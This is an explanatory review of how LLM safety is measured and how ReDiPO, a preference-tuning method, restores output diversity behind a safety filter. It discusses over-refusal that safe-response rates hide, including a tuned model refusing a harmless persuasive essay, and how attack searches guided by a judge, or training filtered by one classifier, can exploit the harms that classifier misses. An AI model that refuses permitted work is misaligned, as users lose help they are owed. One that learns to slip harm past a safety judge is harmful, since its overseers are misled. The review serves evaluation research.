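Refusals normally count as safe, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%, and the rate cannot reveal over-refusal. Empty or incoherent responses also tend to pass, which makes a weak model look careful. Samuel and colleagues found some of these among the responses they sampled from the base version of Qwen3-4B. A response cut off before its dangerous part may pass too. Samuel and colleagues allowed 256 tokens (words or parts of words) for each HarmBench response. The Manacá developers found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of responses,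 and regenerated them all with a limit of 1,024.

They also found that Claude, which they had used to score responses from 1 to 10, refused to score any response to two of the six safety prompts. The software returned each refusal as a normal reply instead of an error, so the average covered only four prompts, and nobody noticed in eight sets of results. The same thing could happen to a safe-response rate. If a judge labels 218 of 240 responses safe and 10 unsafe, and refuses to judge 12, the rate among judged responses is 95.6%, but the rate over all 240 could be anywhere from 90.8% to 95.8%. The missing verdicts probably concern the most sensitive material, so a developer should publish how many there are.

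### Attack success rates

An attack success rate is often 100% minus the safe-response rate. This is the case if a developer samples one response to each harmful request and the classifier counts every response as either safe or a successful attack.

A model's safe-response rate and attack success rate may not add up to 100% if the two classifiers measure different things or the prompts differ. HarmBench's classifier checks whether a response carries out the specific harmful request. If a user asks for malware and the model replies with racist abuse, the attack has failed, but the response is still unsafe. Alami and colleagues used different prompts for the two measures. They calculated a safety score from plain harmful requests and an attack success rate from requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

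Some researchers count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works, which gives a higher figure than the share of harmful responses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that conclusions about which system is safer often rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. A developer comparing a model before and after preference tuning can avoid most of these problems by keeping the prompts, sampling settings and classifier the same.

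### How precise a rate is

A test covers only a sample of possible prompts and responses, so its result needs an interval. The instruct version of Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 10 of 240 HarmBench requests, which is a safe-response rate of 95.8%. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions near 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

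Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of responses, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 230 safe responses out of 240, the interval runs from about 92.5% to 97.7%. If all 240 were safe, it would run from 98.4% to 100%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width.

The Manacá developers enlarged their safety test from 16 prompts to 218 because 16 were too few to distinguish between models with quite different scores. On the smaller test, 15 safe responses (94%) give a 95% confidence interval of 71.7% to 98.9%, which overlaps heavily with the interval of 50.5% to 89.8% for 12 safe responses (75%). On the larger test, their final model scored 97.2%, with an interval of 94.1% to 98.7%. The best of the four other models scored 70.6%, and the upper end of its interval was 76.3%, so the two intervals don't overlap.

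Even a very large test can't reliably distinguish between models that all score near 100%. Alami and colleagues trained Falcon 11B, an open model from 2024, with several preference-tuning methods, and used Llama Guard 3 to classify its responses. The model's combined score on plain and disguised harmful requests rose from 57.64% to 99.90%. On the plain requests, six of the methods scored between 99.81% and 99.87%. With about 14,000 of these prompts, the gap between the best and worst of the six is about eight responses, which is within sampling error. The test shows a large improvement over the starting model, but a developer would need harder prompts to choose among the six methods.

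### Ten safe answers out of ten

Output diversity affects how a developer should read a safe-response rate. Suppose two models each score 98% on a test with ten responses per prompt. One model repeats the same answer to each prompt, so it gives ten safe answers to 98% of prompts and ten unsafe ones to the other 2%. The other model varies its answers, and each answer has an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, so all ten are safe for only about 82% of prompts ($0.98^{10}$).

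If $s$ is the chance of a safe response to a given prompt, the usual safe-response rate is the average of $s$ over all prompts, and the share of prompts whose $k$ responses are all safe is the average of $s^k$. For a given average of $s$, that share is lowest when $s is the same for every prompt and highest when each prompt gets either only safe responses or only unsafe ones. Most models will fall between these extremes.

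Which of the two models is safer depends on how it is used. Someone who sends one prompt once faces the same 2% risk of a harmful answer from both. Someone who tries each prompt ten times gets a harmful answer to 18% of prompts from the varied model, but to only 2% from the repetitive one. However, every user who sends the repetitive model one of those prompts gets a harmful answer. A developer who worries about persistent attackers should publish the share of prompts with only safe answers as well as the safe-response rate.

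Greater output diversity lowers the share of prompts whose ten responses are all rated safe only if some of the new responses are unsafe or the classifier wrongly flags them. Suppose two models give only safe responses, and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of them. If one model repeats the same response ten times for each prompt, and the classifier always gives identical text the same label, 97% of its prompts will have ten responses rated safe. If the other model gives ten different responses to each prompt, and the classifier's errors on them are independent, the figure will be $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. Restoring a model's diversity could therefore lower this measure by 23 points without making any response harmful.

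Repetition also makes the usual interval too narrow, because ten copies of an answer carry no more information than one. For 980 safe responses out of 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 96.9% to 98.7%. If those responses are ten copies of each of 100 answers, the real sample size is 100 and the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. Developers can handle both cases with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. They draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all responses to each one, recalculate the rate and repeat this many times.

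### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The intervals so far treat the classifier's labels as correct. With $f$ (safe responses wrongly flagged) and $m$ (unsafe ones missed) as before, and $\theta$ as the true safe-response rate, the rate it will report on average is

$$p = \theta(1-f) + (1-\theta)m$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

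$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - m}{1 - f - m}$$

The classifier from the previous section wrongly flags 3% of safe responses and misses 20% of unsafe ones. With this classifier, an observed safe-response rate of 95% means a true rate of about 97.4%, and an observed 93% means about 94.8%. The true gap between the two models is 2.6 points instead of 2.

The correction can also lower the safe-response rate. With these error rates, the classifier understates safety when the true rate is above 87% and overstates it below that. If only half of a model's responses were safe, the classifier would label 58.5% of its responses safe.

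The correction adds uncertainty, because a developer has to estimate $f$ and $m$ from responses that people have labelled. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_{\text{safe}}} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_{\text{unsafe}}}}{(1-f-m)^2}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the human-labelled set. Suppose the classifier reports 95% on 1,000 responses, and people have labelled 100 responses of each kind. The corrected rate of 97.4% then has a margin of about 4.6 points either way, compared with 1.4 points for the uncorrected rate. About 85% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in $f$. Labelling 1,000 safe responses instead of 100 would cut the margin to 2.2 points, while labelling more unsafe ones would hardly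 change it. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide which kind of response to label more of.

### Why each model needs its own error rates

Lee and colleagues show that a classifier's error rates can be measured once and used for every model if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether a response is truly safe. But that chance may also depend on the response's style, which differs between models, so the error rates may differ too.

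Suppose 95% of model A's responses are safe, compared with 93% of model B's. The classifier wrongly flags 3% of safe responses from both models and misses 20% of A's unsafe responses. It misses half of B's unsafe responses because B surrounds its harmful answers with warnings. The measured safe-response rates are therefore 93.2% for A and 93.7% for B. If the developer corrects both figures using A's error rates, they become 95.0% for A and 95.7% for B, so the less safe model still appears safer.

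Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data, though the judges graded answers to exam questions, not safety. Fiedler measured judge quality as $J = 1 - f - m$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, it scored 0.67 and 0.64. In one of the two subjects, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction divides by $J$, so any mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate more when the judge is poor.

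Published results for Llama Guard 3 suggest that safety classifiers have the same problem. It labelled only 0.13% of the best Falcon model's answers to plain requests as unsafe, so it must have flagged almost none of the safe answers, unless most of the answers were harmful. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared the same classifier with human labels on 97 responses and found that it wrongly flagged five, or at least 5% of the safe ones. A likely explanation for the difference is that the tuned Falcon model mostly gave plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

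Preference tuning changes how a model writes, which can change how often the classifier wrongly flags safe responses. If a model learns to refuse bluntly, the classifier will probably make fewer of these errors, and the model's safe-response rate may rise even if it gives just as many harmful answers. If the model learns to give more varied answers, the opposite may happen. Developers should therefore have people label the model's responses from both before and after training.

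### How well judges agree with people

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran one of the larger human checks of Llama Guard 3. Three of five authors labelled each of 1,000 responses to harmful requests, 100 from each of ten models, as safe, unsafe or uncertain. When uncertain labels were excluded, the classifier agreed with an individual rater 77.67% of the time on average. The researchers report that this was higher than the agreement among the raters, which was 75.48%.

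That comparison seems to understate how much the raters agreed, because the 75.48% appears to be the share of responses on which all three agreed, which is harder to reach than agreement between two. With the uncertain labels included, all three agreed on 726 responses and two of the three agreed on another 247. Two randomly chosen raters of the same response would therefore agree about 81% of the time, somewhat more often than the raters agreed with Llama Guard 3.

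The raters also differed in strictness. Each labelled 600 responses, and the number they called safe ranged from 300 to 404. A "true" safe-response rate therefore depends partly on who labels the calibration set. The researchers give one overall agreement figure, which can't be used to correct a rate because the correction requires a separate figure for each of the two kinds of error.

Two smaller checks make it possible to work those out. *SARSteer* (2025) gives the full counts for 500 responses, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives enough figures for 270 responses to reconstruct them approximately:

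| Human check | Responses | Agreement | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | 1,000 | 77.7% | not given | not given |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 | 94.8% | 5 | 0 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 86.7% | 10 of about 76 (13%) | 26 of about 194 (13%) |

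The first two rows are for Llama Guard 3. Their agreement figures differ by 17 points, but one check compared the classifier with each rater and the other compared it with the raters' consensus, which probably removed many unclear cases.

The last row shows how a paper's own error rates can mislead. The judge wrongly flagged ten of about 76 safe responses, or about 13%. The researchers report this as 3.7%, and missed harm as 9.6%, because they divide by all 270 responses, and they conclude that the judge is rarely too strict. They also conclude that their attack success rates are lower bounds. This holds when most responses are harmful, as in this sample, but if 95% of a model's responses were safe, the same judge would mark only about 83% as safe.

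Judges are much less accurate when an attacker makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses to attacks that one automatic judge had labelled harmful, and people agreed with the label for only 22% of them. One type of attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes. The paper also tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, which on average did only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only responses that a judge had already flagged, so it left out the many plain refusals that judges label correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence of judges' accuracy on ordinary responses, but it suggests that a search guided by a judge finds the judge's mistakes.

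### When one classifier does every job

A developer may use the same classifier to filter the training data, choose the best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and score the final model. If the classifier consistently misses one kind of harm, all three steps will miss it. The safe-response rate then measures how well the model has learned to produce responses that the classifier labels safe, which may differ from how safe the model is.

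Suppose that before training, 3% of a model's responses contain harm that the classifier always catches and 1% contain harm that it always misses. The measured safe-response rate is 97%, and the true rate is 96%. After training on filtered data, responses with the harm it catches fall to 0.5%, but those with the harm it misses rise to 4%. The measured rate rises to 99.5%, while the true rate falls to 95.5%. Correcting the measured rate with the classifier's error rates from before training would not fix this, because the classifier now misses 89% of unsafe responses instead of 25%.

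Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to screen the chosen responses in their training data and to score the trained models. They reduced the risk of using one classifier for both by reading the chosen responses themselves, but they checked the classifier on responses from ten existing models, not from the models they had trained.

Samuel and colleagues used one judge, gpt-5.4-nano, for two of the three jobs. It filtered their candidate responses and helped to choose the checkpoint. They sampled ten responses from each checkpoint to each of 100 held-out prompts, which were open-ended like the training prompts. They then chose the checkpoint with the highest marginal diversity among those that met a minimum score for following instructions and whose safety score was no more than 0.15 below the starting model's. The safety score was the proportion of responses that this judge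 labelled safe.

An allowance of 0.15 is wide. If the starting model scored 0.99, a checkpoint that scored 0.84 would still qualify, with 150 more unsafe responses per 1,000. Sampling error can't justify this much room, because the interval in the earlier example was only about six points wide, even for a model that repeats itself. The limit doesn't imply that safety fell that far. But the rule selects the most diverse checkpoint within the limit, even if that checkpoint is less safe. The real fall could also be larger than 0.15, because the judge can't count harm that it fails to recognise.

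The final safety test was less circular because HarmBench has its own classifier. By that measure, the chosen models were slightly safer than the ones they started from. But HarmBench contains only harmful requests, while the allowance applied to brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. A model could refuse to help with malware and still put more harmful material into its stories. To check for this, a developer could have people label a random sample of the chosen checkpoint's answers to ordinary prompts, including answers that the filtering judge had passed. A second classifier would be cheaper than human labeling, but it would help only if its mistakes differed from the filtering judge's.

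## A pipeline that filters for safety and then selects for diversity

Samuel and colleagues designed ReDiPO, the method behind the monster examples in the opening section, to restore variety lost in post-training without making the model less safe. ReDiPO first filters candidate responses for safety and quality. It then pairs responses of similar quality and marks the more unusual one in each pair as chosen.

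### Building the pairs

ReDiPO starts with 16 responses to each prompt from a model's base version and 16 from its instruct version, as in the monster example. The prompts come from Dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions.

The instruct model then rewrites each base response in its own style, with instructions to keep the topic, answer, stance, tone and facts. A rambling response about a golem, for example, should become a polished one on the same topic. One of the researchers compared 30 rewrites per model with the originals. The rewrites kept the topic at least partly in 28 cases for OLMo-3-7B, 26 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 21 for Qwen3-4B, whose base version had sometimes produced nothing or gibberish. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for Qwen's 70% runs from 52% to 83%.

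The safety judge evaluates the responses only after the instruct model has rewritten them. The instruct model may already have softened or refused some harmful text, which would make the rewriting a second, uncounted safety filter.

Next, a reward model scores how well each remaining response follows the prompt. ReDiPO drops every response that scores below 85% of the instruct model's average for that prompt. If the average is 20, the cut-off is 17. However, the scores have no fixed range, and when the average is negative, the cut-off is higher than the average. With an average of −10, the cut-off is −8.5, so even an average response is dropped. ReDiPO then drops any prompt that has fewer than ten responses left, or fewer than two from the base model.

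The public code, *ReDiPO* (vsamuel2003), also has a step that drops the base model's responses when the instruct model's responses are clearly better. The paper's counts start at almost 32 responses per prompt, so this step can't have removed many before the safety filter.

ReDiPO measures how unusual each remaining response is by its marginal diversity, which is its distance from the most similar other response to the same prompt:

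$$D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of response $r_i$. This differs from the average distance to all the other responses. Suppose ten responses to the monster request include seven child-spirits with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, two golems with a similarity of 0.95, and one serpent. Any two monsters of different kinds have a similarity of 0.4.

| Kind of monster | Responses | Marginal diversity | Average distance from the other nine |
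|---|---|---|---|
| Child-spirit | 7 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Golem | 2 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Serpent | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

ReDiPO forms every possible pair of responses whose reward scores differ by at most 6 points, and marks the response with the higher marginal diversity as chosen. It ranks the pairs by the gap in marginal diversity, limits each response to 16 pairs, and keeps the top quarter for each prompt.

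The ten monsters form 45 possible pairs, and ReDiPO keeps 11 of them if the monsters are about equally good. The serpent is the chosen response in nine of those 11. In the other two, a child-spirit is chosen over a golem because each golem has a near-copy, even though golems are much rarer. The measure therefore penalizes an unusual idea that occurs twice.

Filtering before selecting for diversity also lets the safety gate influence which of the surviving responses the model learns to prefer. If the gate removes one of the two golem responses, the other's marginal diversity rises from 0.05 to 0.60, and it can become a chosen response. Removing a truly unsafe response benefits its closest surviving neighbour, which may itself be borderline. Samuel and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

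The last step is ordinary DPO, starting from the instruct model. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

### How much each filter removed

The safety gate removed very little compared with the later steps:

| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | 175,648 | 176,352 | 176,376 |
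| Removed as unsafe | 2,114 (1.2%) | 3,586 (2.0%) | 1,834 (1.0%) |
| Removed for low quality | 102,331 (59% of the rest) | 95,749 (55%) | 84,111 (48%) |
| Prompts then dropped | 3,560 (65%) | 2,392 (44%) | 2,035 (37%) |
| Prompts left | 1,925 | 3,095 | 3,452 |
| Preference pairs | 15,957 | 25,577 | 31,185 |

The quality filter removed between 27 and 48 times as many responses as the safety gate, so if filtering made the data less diverse, the quality filter is the more likely cause. LLaMA's base version wrote only about 87,800 of the candidates, so at least 14,500 of the responses the quality filter removed came from the instruct version.

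These counts also limit how far the gate could have shifted the pool away from the base model. Even if every unsafe response came from the base model, its share of the pool would have fallen only from 50% to 49.5% for Qwen3-4B and 49.0% for OLMo-3-7B. If the removals were spread evenly, the KL divergence would be only 0.01 to 0.02. But these averages don't rule out heavy losses on a few prompts, since 1,834 removals are enough to eliminate every response to 57 prompts.

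Every remaining prompt had at least ten responses, which make at least 45 possible pairs, and a quarter of 45 is about 11. Each prompt supplied only eight or nine pairs on average, so the requirement of similar quality must have excluded many others.

A strict filter can preserve most of the data's diversity. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a gate for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness that accepted 1,871 of 54,236 candidates, or 3.45%. The accepted responses covered 184 of the full pool's 200 semantic clusters, while a random sample of the same size covered 187, so most of the loss came from having fewer responses rather than from the gate's criteria. Samuel and colleagues did not compare ReDiPO's filtered data with a random sample of the same size. Doing so would show whether the prompts they lost were of a particular kind.

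### How DivPO and DDPO use diversity

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed DivPO, the method most similar to ReDiPO. Both methods change only how preference pairs are chosen and leave the DPO loss alone, but DivPO has no safety filter. In DivPO, a developer samples responses from one model, scores them with a reward model and sets aside a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The most unusual response in the high-scoring group becomes the chosen one, and the least unusual response in the low-scoring group becomes the rejected one.

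In DivPO, the two responses in a pair usually differ in quality as well as in diversity. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 0 to 20, and the chosen response comes from the top 30% of that range and the rejected one from the bottom 30%. The chosen response then scores at least 14 and the rejected one at most 6. ReDiPO would exclude this pair because the gap is at least 8, which exceeds its limit of 6.

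Lanchantin and colleagues found that DivPO greatly increased diversity on narrow tasks. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and job 10,000 times. On average, 24% of the valid values were unique before training, 20% after DPO and 45% after DivPO. When they asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, a version of DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score.

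DDPO changes the loss instead. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiplied the loss for each pair by a weight:

$$\text{loss} = -\delta_w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The weight $\delta_w$ depends on the chosen response's average distance from the other responses to the prompt. Chung and colleagues rescaled the weights so that the most typical response gets 0 and the average weight is 1. In the monster example, the weight would be 3.8 for a pair in which the serpent is chosen, 3.1 for a golem and 0 for a child-spirit. DDPO therefore gives both golems a high weight, while ReDiPO ranks them last.

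In DDPO, diversity affects the weighting but not which response is chosen. Chung and colleagues trained on stories posted on Reddit, and the story with more votes was the chosen one. If the unusual story had fewer votes, DDPO would still train against it. The weighting also has no effect when a prompt has only two responses, because each is equally far from the other and both get a weight of 1. At least half of the 95,805 training prompts had only two responses.

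Five of the researchers compared the trained models' stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged DDPO's stories more diverse than plain DPO's in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%, but agreed with each other little better than chance (an alpha of 0.12). Before training, Chung and colleagues had removed very long posts and moderators' messages from the data, but they did not filter the stories for safety.

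### Diversity and harmful answers after training

Samuel and colleagues tested diversity on the 100 prompts of NoveltyBench. They drew ten responses to each, and a trained classifier grouped those that gave essentially the same answer. For safety they used 240 HarmBench requests. The ranges are 95% intervals:

| Model | Version | Different answers out of ten | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 8.78 ± 0.30 | 41.3% ± 6.3 |
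| | Instruct | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 4.2% ± 2.5 |
| | DivPO | 2.57 ± 0.34 | 5.0% ± 2.7 |
| | ReDiPO | 6.00 ± 0.50 | 2.9% ± 2.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Base | 8.17 ± 0.40 | 55.4% ± 6.7 |
| | Instruct | 5.57 ± 0.58 | 10.4% ± 3.7 |
| | DivPO | 5.23 ± 0.53 | 9.2% ± 3.8 |
| | ReDiPO | 7.43 ± 0.47 | 8.3% ± 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Base | 8.79 ± 0.30 | 52.5% ± 6.0 |
| | Instruct | 5.16 ± 0.55 | 22.5% ± 5.2 |
| | DivPO | 4.97 ± 0.55 | 25.0% ± 5.4 |
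| | ReDiPO | 7.42 ± 0.52 | 19.2% ± 5.0 |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the diversity gap between the instruct and base versions, and the gains were far larger than the sampling error. Plain DPO did not raise diversity in any of the three models. Telling the instruct models to be original helped less than ReDiPO did, with averages of 3.75 for Qwen3-4B, 6.34 for OLMo-3-7B and 5.21 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. ReDiPO mostly preserved general ability, although LLaMA's accuracy on formatting instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%.

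The evidence that ReDiPO made the models safer is much weaker. The number of harmful answers fell from 10 to 7 for Qwen3-4B, from 25 to 20 for OLMo-3-7B and from 54 to 46 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the intervals overlap heavily for all three models.

Another experiment gives more reason to doubt that ReDiPO made the model safer. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B with nine combinations of two settings: the largest quality gap allowed within a pair and the share of pairs kept. All nine made the model more diverse, with 6.30 to 7.43 different answers out of ten. But the rate of harmful answers ranged from 8.3% to 11.3% and averaged 10.1%, almost the same as the instruct model's 10.4%. The 8.3% in the main results is the lowest of the nine. ReDiPO probably left this model's safety on HarmBench roughly unchanged, which is still a good result for a method that trains on rewritten base-model responses.

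The diversity gains have limits too. Samuel and colleagues count ten different kinds of monster in Qwen3-4B's ten samples after ReDiPO, among them a stone spider and a pool of darkness. But seven of the ten names contain "Glimmer" or "Gloom", and three of the monsters come from a lost child called Elara. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, similarly reports that models trained with other diversity-preserving methods still reused the same emotional arcs and types of opening in their stories.

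### The comparison with DDPO

Samuel and colleagues compared ReDiPO with DDPO separately, on Qwen3-4B and 5,500 of the Reddit prompts. DDPO trained on the human-written stories, while ReDiPO generated and filtered its own responses to the same prompts:

| | Instruct | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers out of ten | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 6.83 ± 0.53 | 5.88 ± 0.42 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 4.2% ± 2.5 | 29.6% ± 5.8 | 7.5% ± 3.1 |
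| Conversation quality, MTBench (1–10) | 7.45 ± 0.32 | 5.29 ± 0.50 | 7.38 ± 0.34 |
| Formatting instructions followed, IFEval | 81.7% ± 3.2 | 56.6% ± 4.3 | 81.7% ± 3.3 |

DDPO gave more diversity than ReDiPO but about four times as many harmful answers. ReDiPO's safety gate may not be the only reason, because the two runs also differ in their loss, the source of their responses and the way they choose pairs. DDPO's model also got much worse at conversation and formatting, which suggests that training an assistant on Reddit stories damaged its post-training in general. A fairer test of the gate would be to train DDPO on the same stories with and without a safety filter.

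ReDiPO looks less safe in this table than in the main experiment. With its safety gate, the model gave 18 harmful answers, compared with 10 for the instruct model and 7 after ReDiPO on the Dolly prompts. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The increase would also fit the earlier toy model, in which training towards a rare safe response made an unsafe one more likely.

### Which steps mattered

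To find out what each part of ReDiPO contributes, Samuel and colleagues removed one at a time when training OLMo-3-7B:

| Version | Different answers out of ten | Harmful answers, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5.57 | 25 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 20 |
| Without the quality filter | 7.21 | 22 |
| Without the limit on quality gaps | 7.18 | 23 |
| Without rewriting | 6.64 | 24 |
| Random pairs | 5.76 | 25 |

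The choice of pairs contributes most to the diversity gain. With random pairs, the model gained almost no diversity, so varied responses in the training data aren't enough. DPO also needs pairs in which the unusual response is consistently labeled as the better one. Rewriting accounts for a smaller but clear part of the gain.

Samuel and colleagues also conclude that the quality filter and the limit on quality gaps protect safety, but they base this on a difference of two or three harmful answers out of 240, which is far too small to show whether they do.

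DivPO may have done so poorly in these tests because its chosen responses are better as well as more unusual than its rejected ones, so the model mainly learns about quality. But ReDiPO lost little diversity in an ablation that allowed large quality gaps. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because DivPO requires such gaps while this version of ReDiPO only permits them.

Other researchers have also found DivPO's approach weak outside its original tasks. Chung and colleagues found that it gave only slightly more varied stories than DPO. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), choosing pairs by DivPO's criteria changed agents' success rates and the variety of their successful strategies by at most 0.02 on average. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same narrow kinds of request, so the gains may not carry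 over to other prompts.

### What the experiments did not test

ReDiPO shows that a developer can keep a safety filter and still restore much of a model's diversity, at least when the prompts are mostly harmless and the filter removes 1% to 2% of responses. Samuel and colleagues say in their introduction that safety filtering helps preserve alignment, but they report no ablation without the filter, so the paper doesn't show what the filter contributes.

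Removing the safety filter might have little effect. If the unsafe responses had stayed in and entered pairs as often as the others, about 2% to 4% of pairs would have contained one. They could have more influence than that share suggests if they were unusual, because ReDiPO would then tend to mark them as chosen. Measuring the effect would require a much larger safety test, since 240 single answers can't reliably detect a change of a few percentage points.

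A safety filter that removes 30% of responses could also affect diversity quite differently. ReDiPO's results provide little evidence about that case, which is more likely when a developer trains a model on harmful requests.

The researchers measured diversity using ten samples at temperature 1, but they measured safety using one answer per request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word or part of a word. If one model refuses a harmful request in 95% of samples and another in 60%, greedy decoding will usually produce a refusal from both. In ten samples, however, the first model has a 40% chance of complying at least once, and the second a 99% chance. ReDiPO is designed to shift probability towards less common answers, so greedy decoding could miss harm that the method might cause.

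HarmBench also leaves out ordinary prompts, and the rule for choosing checkpoints allowed some loss of safety on those. Samuel and colleagues did not measure over-refusal either. The instruct version of Qwen3-4B agreed to write a persuasive essay presenting the Syrian civil war as a purely internal conflict, but the model refused after ReDiPO. HarmBench counts this refusal as an improvement. Only a test with harmless requests about war and politics could show whether the model had also become too cautious.

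All three models have between four and eight billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run. The results may differ for larger models or when developers retrain all the weights.

### Replications and later methods

No independent replication of ReDiPO seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Most related work aims for diversity and quality without filtering for safety. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, extends DDPO's weight with scores for novelty, surprise and quality.

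Other researchers reward diversity during reinforcement learning, while the model is generating new responses. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) optimises both quality and variety of meaning. Diversified GRPO, a baseline in *Creative Priming* (2026), multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score, so an unusual but useless response gets almost no reward. A developer could add safety as a third factor, equal to 0 for an unsafe response and 1 for a safe one. This safety gate would check the model's current responses, whereas ReDiPO's gate checks a fixed set once, before training. But the model would have many chances to find harmful responses that the classifier misses.

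*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a later method that combines a safety classifier with what its developers call diversity, meaning a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour. The researchers joined difficult safety prompts to ordinary requests and sampled eight responses to each combination. They labelled the responses with Llama Guard 3 and dropped any prompt whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe. For each remaining prompt, they paired the safe response that a reward model scored highest with the unsafe one that it scored lowest. This is a form of the safe-over-unsafe rule, and always choosing the highest-scoring safe response does not reward the model for varying its safe answers.

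## Safety regressions after preference tuning

A safety regression is a fall in safety after further training. It can happen even if every response in the training data is harmless, because a safety gate controls what text the model trains on but not how the model generalises from it. Suppose a user asks for a party invitation, and the chosen response is a full invitation while the rejected one is two questions about the party. A safety classifier would pass both, but training on this pair with DPO could make the model more likely to comply in general, including with a request for a phishing email. As the earlier four-response example showed, an unsafe answer can gain probability even without such generalisation.

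### Plain DPO on three models

The clearest regression in the ReDiPO experiments came from the control, in which Samuel and colleagues kept the quarter of each prompt's pairs with the largest differences in reward score. In these pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed instructions better, and safety was not compared. After training on them, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 36.7% of HarmBench requests, up from 22.5%. The other two models changed little. Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 4.2% to 6.3%, and OLMo-3-7B's fell from 10.4% to 9.2%.

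The researchers also counted the requests on which each trained model's answer changed from safe to unsafe, or the reverse. These counts allow a paired test, which is more sensitive than comparing two rates because both versions of a model answer the same 240 requests. Requests on which the two versions agree give no information about which is safer. If training had no effect on safety, each changed answer would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With $n$ changed answers, of which $k$ went in the less common direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

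$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\Big/\,2^{n}\right)$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It gives the following results:

| Model | Training | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Plain DPO | 40 | 4 | 0.00000002 |
| | DivPO | 23 | 17 | 0.43 |
| | ReDiPO | 7 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain DPO | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| | ReDiPO | 1 | 4 | 0.38 |
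| OLMo-3-7B | Plain DPO | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| | ReDiPO | 4 | 9 | 0.27 |

The regression in LLaMA after plain DPO is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of requests. ReDiPO's improvement on the same model could be chance, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 7 to 15 about one time in eight. Over all three models, ReDiPO's counts add up to 12 against 28 (p about 0.02), which is weak evidence of a real improvement. But its OLMo run was the safest of nine settings that the researchers tried, and without that run p rises to about 0.05. A small net change can hide many individual changes. In the DivPO row, 40 answers changed, but the number of harmful ones rose by only six.

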